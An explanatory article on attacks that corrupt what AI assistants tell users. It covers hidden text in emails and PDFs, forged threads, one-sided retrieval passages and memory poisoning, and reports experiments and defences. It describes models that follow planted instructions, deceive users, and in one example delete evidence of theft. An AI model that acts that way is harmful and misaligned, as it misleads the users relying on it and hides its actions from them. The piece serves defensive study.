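# Manipulating users through what AI assistants tell them: slanted summaries and relayed persuasion

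## What does it mean to attack the report instead of the action?

AI assistants built on large language models now do much of people's reading for them, including emails, contracts, product reviews, search results and long threads, and tell them what they found. Anyone who can influence what the assistant reads may therefore be able to influence what the user hears, believes and decides. Much security research on assistants is about a related danger, in which planted text makes the assistant itself do something harmful, such as sending private files to a stranger. In the attacks described here, the assistant gives the user a misleading account and the user acts on it, so the assistant itself may do nothing forbidden.

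Suppose a bookkeeper at a small furniture maker asks her assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message comes from a timber supplier whose email account a thief has taken over. It gives new bank details for an unpaid invoice, above the supplier's usual footer asking customers to confirm any change of bank account by phone. It also contains a passage in white type on a white background, which she won't see but her email software passes to the assistant. In the summary, the assistant tells her that the supplier has moved banks, that her firm has already confirmed the change, and that payment is due today. She makes the payment herself. The assistant has no access to the bank, and a log of its actions would show only that it read one email and wrote one summary, as she asked.

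### Instructions and reading matter in one input

The bookkeeper is the assistant's principal, the person it works for. Developers use the word more broadly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users of those products as principals. From here on, "the user" means the person the assistant works for. The report is anything the assistant tells the user about what it read or did, such as a summary, an answer, a recommendation or a message that a task is finished.

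Neither the supplier nor the thief is a principal. Anthropic's document classes emails, web pages and search results as "conversational inputs", and says Claude should treat any instruction in them as information, not as a command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, the "Chain of Command", in which an instruction's authority depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user.

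These are aims for how a model should behave, and the way applications feed it text does not enforce them. An application typically joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside material into one long text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and that nothing in this process separates instructions from data. If a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application, the model may comply. Programmers largely solved an older problem of this kind, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, because databases can keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that anyone will solve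 prompt injection as cleanly.

The CV trick is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the assistant reads and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the conversation. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to place content somewhere the assistant will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. Hiding the text, so that software passes it to the model but a person viewing the page or email does not see it, makes the attack harder to notice but isn't required.

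Outside text can also reach the model less directly. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection, such as a company wiki or the open web, and the model uses them to answer. An attacker who gets a false document into that collection can corrupt the answer without giving any instruction. Many assistants also store notes between sessions, and an attacker who plants content there (memory poisoning) can slant answers long after the original page is gone. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, includes a small demonstration in which a test assistant saved part of an injected text to its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation. It then read the notes and came under the injection's control again.

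### Slanted summaries and relayed persuasion

A slanted summary misleads its reader about the source by changing, omitting, adding or reweighting content in someone else's interest. The bookkeeper's summary left out the request to phone and added a confirmation that never happened. A summary can also mislead without saying anything false. For example, a digest of forty hotel reviews could be accurate in every sentence but open with the swimming pool and mention the bedbugs only in its last line.

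Relayed persuasion is a third party's attempt to influence the user, delivered in the assistant's own voice. The assistant may describe its source correctly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who controls only the content attached to its own product and knows nothing about the customer, whom the assistant does know. Generic directions in the seller's content lead the assistant to keep that product prominent, connect its real features to the customer's real needs, and offer help with setting it up. The facts can all be right and the customer still makes the choice, but the seller has decided in advance which product the assistant will favor. Many attacks would combine both forms, as the false confirmation and the "due today" did in the bookkeeper's case.

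Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, call the broader pattern "agent-mediated deception" and describe it as a two-stage attack that targets the assistant first, then the person through it. They contrast it with phishing, where the message comes from a stranger and the recipient has some reason to be wary. In their phrase, a person who has handed over a task asks "Is this done?", while the recipient of a strange email would ask "Is this safe?"

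The definitions of an attack used to test defences often leave out the report. In *AgentVisor* (2026), a proposed defence for AI agents (assistants that can use software tools), the adversary is trying to cause an unauthorized tool call. *CounterSteer* (2026), another defence, counts a compromise only when an attacker gets the agent to call a tool of the attacker's choosing or to put the attacker's content into a targeted setting of a legitimate one. By either definition, the bookkeeper's assistant was not compromised, so a defence could score perfectly on such a test without helping her. Attacks on the action and on the report can also occur together. Li and colleagues describe a mail assistant that steals because of a malicious email and then deletes the evidence, so the user gets a false picture of what it did.

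You can seldom tell from a single bad summary whether it reflects an attack or ordinary error, because language models also drop qualifications and invent details unprompted. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, Microsoft's Bing Chat misdescribed an article when an injection was present and described it correctly without one, but the researchers could not tell whether the injection alone caused the error or the model's own earlier answers had made it worse. The best evidence of an attack therefore comes from comparing many reports on the same material with and without the planted content.

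### Who might do it

The most obvious attackers are the people who write what assistants read, such as job applicants, sellers, website owners, and anyone who can send an email. They need no technical access, and many already have a reason to want a more favorable summary.

Other attackers get their text into the assistant's input through the user. Greshake and colleagues mention a web page that adds instructions to whatever a visitor copies from it, so that the visitor unknowingly pastes them into a chatbot. They also mention persuading people to try a prompt written in a language they cannot read. A link that opens an assistant with a request already filled in requires only one click. Attackers can also use plugins, because a plugin's description and output go into the same input as everything else.

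The business that operates the assistant can also attack the report, and it doesn't need to inject anything because it writes the assistant's standing instructions. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see these instructions, and to follow even unusual ones if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, with less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. Recommending a shop's own goods is ordinary commerce if customers know the assistant belongs to the shop. It becomes an attack on the report when the instructions lead the assistant to mislead the people relying on it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this case from the one they study, in which the assistant is benign and the pressure comes from outside. The distinction matters for defence because filtering incoming web pages doesn't stop an operator from misleading users through its instructions.

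### From the page to the decision

For any of these people to succeed, four things have to happen:

1. The assistant reads the material.
2. The report changes.
3. The user believes the changed report.
4. The user acts on it.

Each link needs its own evidence. A poisoned page that no search ever retrieves harms nobody, and a doctored summary may be so odd that the reader laughs at it. Written as probabilities, each one conditional on the links before it, the chain is

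P(harm) = P(read) × P(changed, if read) × P(believed, if changed) × P(acted on, if believed).

Suppose, with invented figures, that these are 50%, 30%, 60% and 50%. Multiplying them gives 4.5%, the share of users who come to harm. A laboratory study that gives the assistant the poisoned page and checks only its summary would find an attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen result appears) of 30%, nearly seven times as high. Even at 4.5%, one poisoned page would harm 450 of every ten thousand people who ask their assistants about the topic.

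The formula is a simplification. People sometimes approve things without forming any belief about them, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, can merge the last two links. The formula is still useful for checking what a study has measured. Wang and colleagues note that studies in their field can show that an assistant's recommendation has shifted without establishing that anyone acts on it. They therefore counted separately how often the assistant recommended the seller's product and how often the user then authorized it. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the assistant, the full attack raised authorizations by an average of 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points, depending on the test environment. But language models played all the users, so the study tests the final link only in simulation and does not establish how real customers would respond.

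### Where the idea came from

Greshake and colleagues described attacks on the report in 2023, when they introduced indirect prompt injection. They listed data theft, fraud and self-spreading malicious prompts among the technique's uses, and gave "manipulated content" its own heading. They observed that manipulated content targets the model's main task, which is to relay the information a person asked for, while the other attacks have the model carry out a malicious side task.

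They tested it on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, by putting instructions in the invisible comments of web pages open in the browser. They got it to give wrong summaries of search results, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, produce undisclosed advertising, and lean conservative or liberal on topics the injected text never mentioned. When told to avoid *The New York Times* as a source, it searched for evidence to justify doing so. In one session it supported the claim that the newspaper had lost its credibility by citing an article about Twitter removing its verification badge. The attacker had supplied only the goal, and the model found this weak evidence itself.

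This work was persuasive evidence that a report could be changed, and the researchers say their prompts often worked on the first attempt. But it tested only a short part of the attack chain. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers used local files and prepared content instead of planting anything on the public web, so they did not test whether a search would pick up a poisoned page. They measured no success rates and left studies of how far people would be deceived to later work. They predicted that the danger would be greatest when the user cannot easily check the answer because the source is very long or in a foreign language.

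By 2026 there was enough of this research to need classifying. In *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) cover all content built into a web page or other digital resource to misdirect an AI agent. They divide these traps into six classes, according to which part of the system is attacked. They expect companies to use them for covert product endorsements, criminals to steal data, and states to spread misinformation.

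| Class | Target | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Code that a browser does not display alters the summary of a page |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Loaded or authoritative wording tilts a summary, with no command in it |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document collection come back as facts |
| Behavioural control | Action | Planted commands make an agent send out private data |
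| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fabricated financial report sets off a cascade among trading agents |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A harmless-looking technical summary wins a non-expert's approval |

This scheme has no single category for attacks on the report. The top three rows describe ways of changing what the assistant tells its user, and the bottom row describes the purpose of the change. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes the bookkeeper's problem more closely. It sorts attacks by the gap they exploit, with separate categories for attacks on evidence and attacks on human comprehension, and notes that an attacker may shape what generated summaries contain or omit when defenders rely on them.

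Human-in-the-loop traps are the least developed part of the DeepMind paper. Franklin and colleagues suggest that future traps might wear reviewers down until they approve anything, or get the assistant to hand its user a malicious link. They call this class and the systemic one more theoretical than the better-understood kinds of trap. Franklin made a stronger claim in public. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes him as writing that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. Both statements can be true, because a proof of concept may demonstrate only part of an attack. The paper's main example of a human-in-the-loop trap is an incident report in which invisible text made summarizing tools repeat ransomware commands as steps for fixing a computer. This is evidence that the summaries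 can be manipulated, but the paper only predicts that users would be *likely* to follow the instructions.

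## How can hidden instructions change what a summary says?

The bookkeeper saw a short email about new bank details, while her assistant received a longer one. For the extra text to change her summary, the thief has to hide a passage from her view, and her software has to extract it and merge it with the genuine message. The model then has to treat the planted passage as more authoritative and leave the disagreement out of the summary. Gibney, who works for the security vendor Forcepoint, tested this whole sequence in a laboratory for *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (August 2026).

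### One email, twenty summaries

Gibney built an add-in for Microsoft Outlook that passes an email's headers and body to a small program. The program joins them into a single prompt, sends it to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and returns the summary to the add-in. The standing instructions were two short sentences telling the model to summarize the email, with no warning that the email might contain instructions too.

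He then made two copies of a business email and added a passage in white, zero-size text to one of them. In Outlook, the copies looked the same except for some extra white space above the sign-off. A person opening the altered copy saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009. The other 472 characters were hidden text that called the visible message a superseded draft, gave other details as the authoritative record, and told the summarizer not to mention the draft or the notice.

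Gibney ran each copy ten times at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's word choice. He had decided beforehand which details to look for.

| Detail in the summary | Clean email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| False sum, EUR 46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Genuine contact, Diego Siciliani | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
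| Genuine deadline, 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false sum was more than five times the real one. None of the injected summaries mixed the two versions or hinted that a second one existed. Seeing two different sums would give a reader a reason to open the email, but these summaries gave only one. The instruction to keep quiet probably helped, though Gibney didn't test a version without it.

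He acknowledges the test's limits. He tested one message on one model, and he calls a pipeline with no safeguards the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The result might not hold at higher temperatures. Ten runs at temperature 0 are close to one run repeated ten times, so the perfect score shows that the result is stable for this email but is little evidence of how many other emails would work. Because the planted passage was both invisible and phrased as an instruction, the test can't show which property mattered.

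According to ReversingLabs, another security vendor, Gibney makes the stronger claim that the attack works reliably in production conditions. His own write-up, which describes synthetic data in an isolated laboratory, doesn't support that. The ReversingLabs article also quotes Steve Wilson, co-chair of an AI security project at the non-profit OWASP, who calls the test "a good educational demonstration" of a problem that his project listed in 2023.

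### Two texts in one file

Hiding text is easy because common file formats store more than they show. In a PDF, for example, the font sets the shape drawn for each character code, while a separate table gives the letter that other software extracts for that code. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that the PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. A page can therefore display "SAFE" while the extracted text reads "FRAUD", with no invisible passage anywhere in the file. Keeping them separate has legitimate uses in search and accessibility. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes a technique, older than today's language models, that attackers used to show people one text and online services another.

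Under Liu and Ming's definition, software extracts a document's text faithfully if it meets two conditions. First, the extracted text contains no important claim that is missing from what a person can see in the document or contradicts it. Second, it leaves out nothing visible that would change the result of the user's task. Liu and Ming apply the same conditions to the model's answer. In Gibney's test, the extracted text broke only the first condition, because it contained the whole visible message plus the hidden passage. The summary broke both, because it replaced the sum and omitted the deadline.

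An attacker can also add a claim without changing anything else. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a compliance report in an Office file. Hidden text claims a security certification, and the description attached to a drawing claims that the vendor is approved. Common extraction tools return the hidden text as ordinary report content, so a false certification can enter a vendor assessment as if the document stated it.

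A summary can also omit something because the person sees text that the model doesn't. Some extraction tools read only the main body of an Office document. In the same paper's example, a manual states a pressure limit in plain view but outside the body, and the model summarizes the manual without it. Nothing in such a summary is false. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are hard to catch because, unlike false statements, they leave no words in the summary for a checker to look up in the source.

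Liu and Ming's experiments also help answer the question that Gibney's couldn't. They planted claims and wrong answers with no commands attached, using 25 kinds of mismatch between the displayed page and the extracted text. In March 2026, they submitted the files to seven commercial services, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. Every service included planted material in its answers for between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches. The threshold for success was lenient, at one in ten tries, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations worked at least eight times in ten. The planted material never appeared in 1,260 control runs without the mismatch.

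A hidden claim can change a report even when it contains no command. The model is still obeying its user in these cases, because it faithfully reports the text that the software gave it. Training models to refuse planted commands therefore wouldn't solve this problem.

Whether hidden text reaches the model depends largely on how the service reads files. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put white or tiny text into PDFs and found that it reached ChatGPT's web service but not Gemini's. A reading tool from Mistral picked up the text when he supplied the PDF but missed it when he supplied a picture of the page. Pictures help because the model gets the same pixels a person sees. However, Liu and Ming found one web service that ignored hidden text in short PDFs but let it through in longer ones, possibly because it switched to text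 extraction.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

Gibney's 100% is far above the rates in other summarizing experiments. For *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built about 280 web pages, half of them with a concealed instruction, and gave two models both the full code of each page and its visible text. Meta's Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 injected pages (29%) and Google's Gemma 9B on 22 (16%). Verma and Yadav tried eight hiding places, including image descriptions, but the models only followed instructions hidden in transparent text, hidden scripts, comments and page descriptions in the code.

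Verma and Yadav judged success by hand, checking whether each summary showed the influence the instruction intended. One instruction told the model to write like a pirate, and it did. This was a failure of control, but a reader would notice it at once, and the summary kept the facts about the page. The 16% and 29% therefore measure how often summaries followed the hidden instructions, and the share that would quietly mislead someone could be much lower. The paper also reports how similar the clean and injected summaries were, but it doesn't compare two summaries of the same clean page, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference came from the attack rather than ordinary variation.

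Models follow hidden instructions even less often when the instructions come from real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected 100 such instructions and had 13 models summarize the pages in four formats, for 5,200 runs. Small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and commercial models in 0.6%. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. Many of the instructions were crude attempts to disrupt automated readers, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a careful attacker who wants a believable summary would succeed.

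Instructions succeeded in 3.9% of runs when the model got plain text, but only 1.1% when it got the page's code and 0.2% when it got the website's entire raw response. The code shows when a passage is invisible or sits in a comment, and without it the passage looks like any other sentence. Part of the difference is spurious, because the raw responses were too long for some models and 25.8% of those runs ended in errors. Still, the finding may help explain Gibney's result. His 537 visible and 472 hidden characters add up to exactly the 1,009 that the model received, so his program had apparently removed the code that would have shown the passage was hidden.

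### When the report is a verdict

A recommendation to accept or reject something is harder for a decision-maker to check than a summary of an invoice, which at least includes a sum. Most experiments on such recommendations concern peer review, in which experts judge a manuscript for a journal or conference. Some reviewers now have a chatbot judge the manuscript for them, and some authors have put hidden requests for praise in their papers.

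In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) made deliberately flawed versions of one urology paper, then hid a sentence of praise and a recommendation to accept in white type. Three small models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) went from never recommending acceptance to recommending it almost every time. They also found all the planted flaws in only 8.5% of reviews, down from 18.9%, so an editor would get a more favorable verdict and fewer reasons to doubt it. Because the study used a single manuscript, repeating the runs can't show how other papers would fare.

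In a larger study, *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots for recommendations on 180 medical manuscripts. They then hid text in the manuscripts requesting the opposite recommendation and asked again. In a third round, they told the chatbots to ignore any recommendation inside a manuscript and to report it.

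| Chatbot | Verdict reversed | Reversed despite the warning | Hidden text noticed after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Overall, the hidden text reversed 84.4% of recommendations without the warning and 76.8% with it. Chatbots clearly could notice the text and still follow it. But these figures mostly reflect an attack that no author would want to make. The chatbots had accepted most manuscripts in the first round, so the hidden text pushed for rejection in 643 of the 720 tests. In the other 77, it pushed for acceptance and changed the verdict 58 times, or 75%. Tomazini and colleagues didn't repeat the first round unchanged, so some reversals may be due to chance, although chance can't explain why DeepSeek turned all 177 of its acceptances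 into rejections.

A generous starting point can also hide an attack's power. The useful measure is

effect = P(verdict, with hidden text) − P(verdict, without it).

Keuper ran this comparison on 1,000 conference submissions. GPT-5-nano accepted 94% of them with no injection, 99% with a favorable one and none with an unfavorable one. GPT-5-mini accepted 54% with no injection, 100% with a favorable one and none with an unfavorable one.

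The same ceiling probably explains some weak results. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested two rejected papers with a hidden request that had been used in real preprints. GPT-4o's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The team's own, more carefully designed prompts generally worked. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden request raised the average rating across 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21, and hardly changed which topics the reviews discussed.

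### Are newer models safer?

Some newer models resist hidden instructions better than older ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers, using a doctored font to make a hidden order look like a harmless copyright notice. They looked at papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the attack. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, raised its score for 26 to 96% of these papers, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did so for 7 to 13%. Google's models showed no such improvement, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all raising their scores for roughly three quarters of the papers.

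Hidden instructions may affect a review even if its score stays the same. With GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of critical remarks fell for about 30 to 41% of the papers. The instructions may have softened these reviews, but some of the effect could be noise, because the measure counts only reviews that became milder.

Tests of AI agents also suggest that more capable models aren't always more robust, though these tests measured harmful actions, not misleading summaries. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Model family and training method predicted robustness better than capability did.

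You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether hidden text will change its output. In the peer-review test, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score for only 9 to 13% of papers, but it repeated Gibney's false sum ten times out of ten. One likely reason is the wording. Li, Xiong and colleagues used a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions and write a positive review, and developers have trained models to resist such orders. Gibney's passage looked like a correction to the record.

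### Attackers who write the evidence

Experiments on security logs support that explanation. Logs record what happens on a network, and security teams increasingly have assistants summarize them. Intruders can put their own text in a log because it includes details they supply, such as the web address requested and the username tried. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added instructions to these fields in artificial logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini. When the model had to label each entry, direct orders to ignore its instructions never got an attack labeled harmless, but a false claim to speak for the security team did so 68% of the time when the model had no safeguards.

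Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. The most effective method, which imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, succeeded in 17% of labeling trials and 96% of summary trials, again without safeguards. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a summary leaves the model more to decide, such as which evidence to mention and how to express doubt. They report that most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack or played it down, and that none explicitly labeled it benign. But the sample summary they print does call the entry benign, so that breakdown is less reliable than the 96% figure. They also tested only one model, which is old.

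A log summarizer may never see the poisoned entry, because a search step first picks which entries to pass on. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured this with five small open models and 2,250 runs. It counted an attack as successful if the summary passed on the attacker's contact address, and 16.1% of attacks succeeded overall. With ten log entries, one of them poisoned, the rate was 60.4%. With a hundred, the rate was zero because the search never fetched the poisoned entry, so this result doesn't show whether the models would have resisted. When the researchers disguised the entry as a relevant security event, the search fetched it from the hundred every time, but still no attack succeeded. Small batches like the ten-entry one are common in real work, for example when an analyst narrows a search to a handful of suspicious events.

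## How can ordinary text slant a summary without giving any instruction?

A model that followed only its user's instructions could still give her a misleading summary. To summarize, it has to choose which statements to repeat, which to rely on when two conflict, and how much space to give each, and it bases those choices mostly on the text itself. Someone who writes part of that text can slant the summary by stating something false, including many accurate arguments for one side, or getting an opinion saved in the assistant's memory. A filter that looks for planted commands won't catch such text because it contains none.

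### A forged email in plain view

Gibney's August test couldn't show whether the model repeated the false invoice details because they were hidden or because they came with an instruction. In September 2026, Forcepoint published a second test that separated the two. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the design, and *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a longer account on a Japanese security news site, gives the results.

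The genuine email mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. Gibney put a forged second message into its body, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject lines, so that the email looked like a thread. The forged message changed the review date to 3 September and the invoice amount to €46,200. He made six versions, with the forged message in plain view, below thirty blank lines, or hidden, each with and without an explicit command to the AI. The summarizer processed every version ten times.

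All 60 summaries contained the false sum and the false date, including the ten from the version with nothing hidden and no command. According to Forcepoint, the model used the forged header lines to judge which message was newer. Preferring the newer message is sensible because later emails in a real thread often correct earlier ones. But replies carry earlier messages as ordinary text, so anyone can forge header lines by typing a name and a date into the body of an email.

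The command did affect what else the summaries said. In all three versions with a command, the summaries left out all four genuine facts that Gibney had chosen in advance. With thirty blank lines and no command, half of the genuine information disappeared. So the false sum can get into a summary without any instruction, but an instruction helps keep the true sum out.

The test has the same weaknesses as the August one, and at temperature 0 the sixty runs provide little more evidence than six would. 三村 warns against treating the result as a flaw in Claude or Outlook, and notes that Forcepoint was not reporting a real attack. A person might also be fooled by a forged thread in plain view, but she would have more evidence to judge it by than the summary's reader, because she could see that the "second email" never arrived in her inbox as a separate message.

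### Accurate passages from one side

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, study an attacker who tries to avoid false statements, which checking could expose. The attacker publishes passages that are meant to be accurate but all favor one side of an open question, such as whether governments should tighten carbon regulations. An assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation then finds these passages and bases its answer on them. The attacker cannot alter the search tool, the model or the documents already in the collection.

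To measure slant, Wu and Saxena use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They take several passages that answer the same question in different ways and find the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Because the topic is the same throughout, this direction should mostly reflect the disagreement. The slant of any passage *d* is then its position along that direction:

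PS(d) = u · E(d),

where E(d) is the passage's embedding, u is the direction, and PS stands for "polarization score". Which side comes out positive is arbitrary. The effect of an attack on the search results is the average score of the retrieved passages with the attack, minus the average without it. Wu and Saxena compare the assistant's answers in the same way.

To check the score, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. Its ranking closely matched the score's, with a correlation of 0.91. The score is therefore a reasonable way to order passages, at least by a language model's standard. But its units mean nothing by themselves, so a shift in the score doesn't measure how far a reader would be misled.

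The attack works because the search step gives the model only a few documents, five in these experiments. It picks the ones most similar to the question. Similarity measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether the passage is right or whether the five together are balanced. An article written to answer one exact question can easily outrank a long encyclopedia page that covers the subject in passing.

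Suppose the furniture maker asks an assistant whether the workshop should switch to water-based lacquer. The assistant's search returns five passages. Their slant scores, listed below, are invented, and a positive score means the passage supports the switch. A company that sells solvent-based lacquer then publishes two accurate articles about water-based finishes that failed.

| Rank | Before | Slant | After | Slant |
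|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Durability test | +0.3 | Company article | −0.7 |
| 2 | Complaint about drying times | −0.4 | Company article | −0.7 |
| 3 | Trade magazine comparison | +0.2 | Durability test | +0.3 |
| 4 | Health agency page on fumes | +0.6 | Complaint about drying times | −0.4 |
| 5 | Buyer's guide | +0.3 | Trade magazine comparison | +0.2 |
| Average | | +0.20 | | −0.26 |

Four of the five passages used to favor the switch, but now three oppose it. Nothing was deleted from the collection, but the health agency's page ranks sixth and the model receives only the top five, so even a faithful summary of those passages would omit the fumes.

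In general, if *r* of *k* retrieved passages are replacements, the average moves by

shift = (r / k) × (slant of the new passages − slant of those they displaced).

In this example, the average shifts by 2/5 × (−0.7 − 0.45), or −0.46. If the assistant read twenty passages instead of five, and the two articles displaced passages with the same slant as before, the shift would be only −0.115. Reading more passages weakens the attack, although an attacker can respond by publishing more articles.

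Wu and Saxena tested this on 452 controversial questions with a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages, adding one, five or ten slanted passages per question. Without a defence, the search lost between 15% and 98% of the relevant genuine passages it had previously found, depending on how many slanted passages they added. In the worst case, the top five results held 98 times as many planted passages as relevant genuine ones. The answers of all three models (Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1) then moved toward the attacker's side by similar amounts, despite instructions to think critically.

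These conditions favored the attacker. The attacker's ten passages were about as many as the collection already held on each question, whereas a popular question on the open web may have thousands of pages. The models also had instructions to form their own conclusion, not just list what the passages said. An assistant that set out who argued what might have passed on less of the slant. The attack was weaker on two other collections, which had narrower questions, because a question with a nearly fixed answer leaves less room to take sides.

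The accuracy of the planted passages is also less certain than the paper suggests. An automated fact-checker supported 73% to 79% of the claims it could verify in them, compared with 63% in the genuine passages, which suggests that fact-checking may not stop this attack. But the checker disputed more than a third of the verifiable claims in the genuine passages, and Wu and Saxena acknowledge that it is unreliable and judges sentences out of context. They say they instructed the model that wrote the planted passages to be factually correct, yet their printed prompt specifies only a persuasive article with a given stance and strength. Some of the effect may therefore come from ordinary exaggeration.

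The proposed defence, BiasDef, relies on the fact that planted passages must be unusually relevant and one-sided to work. It finds the relevance score at which the pattern of slant above differs most from the pattern below, and discards every passage above that score. This removed all the planted passages from the top five for over 70% of questions and made the shift in the answers 2.5 to 8.6 times smaller, depending on the model and collection. An attacker can evade BiasDef by writing milder passages, but these also have less effect. BiasDef also discards some of the best-matching genuine passages. With no attack under way, the search's score for finding relevant passages fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

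### Opinions that stay in memory

The lacquer company has to appear in the search results each time someone asks, but an opinion in the assistant's memory is already there. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) tested this in *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper for a May 2027 conference. They used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer and keeps notes between sessions, and gave it a daily job of summarizing popular social media threads. The threads included some of the 7,000 comments they had written to favor a product, a politician, a policy or one side of a celebrity rumor. These comments read like ordinary opinions and contain no instructions. The test ran on a private copy of a social network, so no real users saw them.

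Later they asked the agent for recommendations and opinions on those subjects and counted how often it took the attacker's side. Six smaller models did so 97.9% of the time on average, with none below 96%, compared with 17.9% when the memory was clean. GPT-5.5 did so 91.0% of the time, compared with 41.8% with a clean memory. Its baseline is high because even then it usually picked a side, but it opposed the attacker's position as often as it supported it.

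The paper's list of contributions and detailed results show that these figures cover only two tasks, recommendations and opinion questions, although the abstract attributes them to four. Seo and colleagues tested email summaries and email drafting separately.

The summary results are the most relevant to the bookkeeper, and GPT-5.5 did better on them than GPT-5.4 mini. The test used 120 emails, with equal numbers supporting, opposing and neutral toward each subject. When the planted memories were favorable, GPT-5.4 mini's summaries matched the attacker's side in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the subject. GPT-5.5's summaries matched it in only 33.3% of cases for celebrity rumors and 50% for politics. Since a third of the emails already supported the attacker's side, a summarizer with no memory should match it about a third of the time, so the 33.3% is consistent with the planted memories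 having no effect. GPT-5.5 did worse when it wrote emails for the user. If she had expressed no view, its drafts leaned toward the planted opinion at least 93% of the time.

The attack behind the headline figures needs more than a few opinionated comments, as the paper's own results show. The user must also install a "skill", an add-on published by the attacker that tells the agent how to do a particular job. This skill recognizes the attacker's comments by a statistical pattern in their wording, saves them to memory, and has the agent note which future decisions they bear on. Seo and colleagues removed these functions in turn for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how often the model took the attacker's side.

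| Condition | Products | Celebrity rumors | Policies | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 27% | 45% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Comments in the feed, no special treatment | 22% | 6% | 3% | 13% |
| Skill picks out and saves the comments | 83% | 14% | 85% | 84.5% |
| Skill also notes when they are relevant | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

When the attacker's comments were in the feed but had no help from the skill, the model took the attacker's side less often than with a clean memory on three of four subjects, because the many genuine comments outweighed the attacker's. The attack therefore does rely on an instruction, but that instruction is in the skill, separate from the opinion in the comments. This separation makes both hard to detect. A language model acting as a filter flagged all 7,000 comments when they included an order to remember them, but only seven when they didn't. None of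 eight security scanners flagged the skill.

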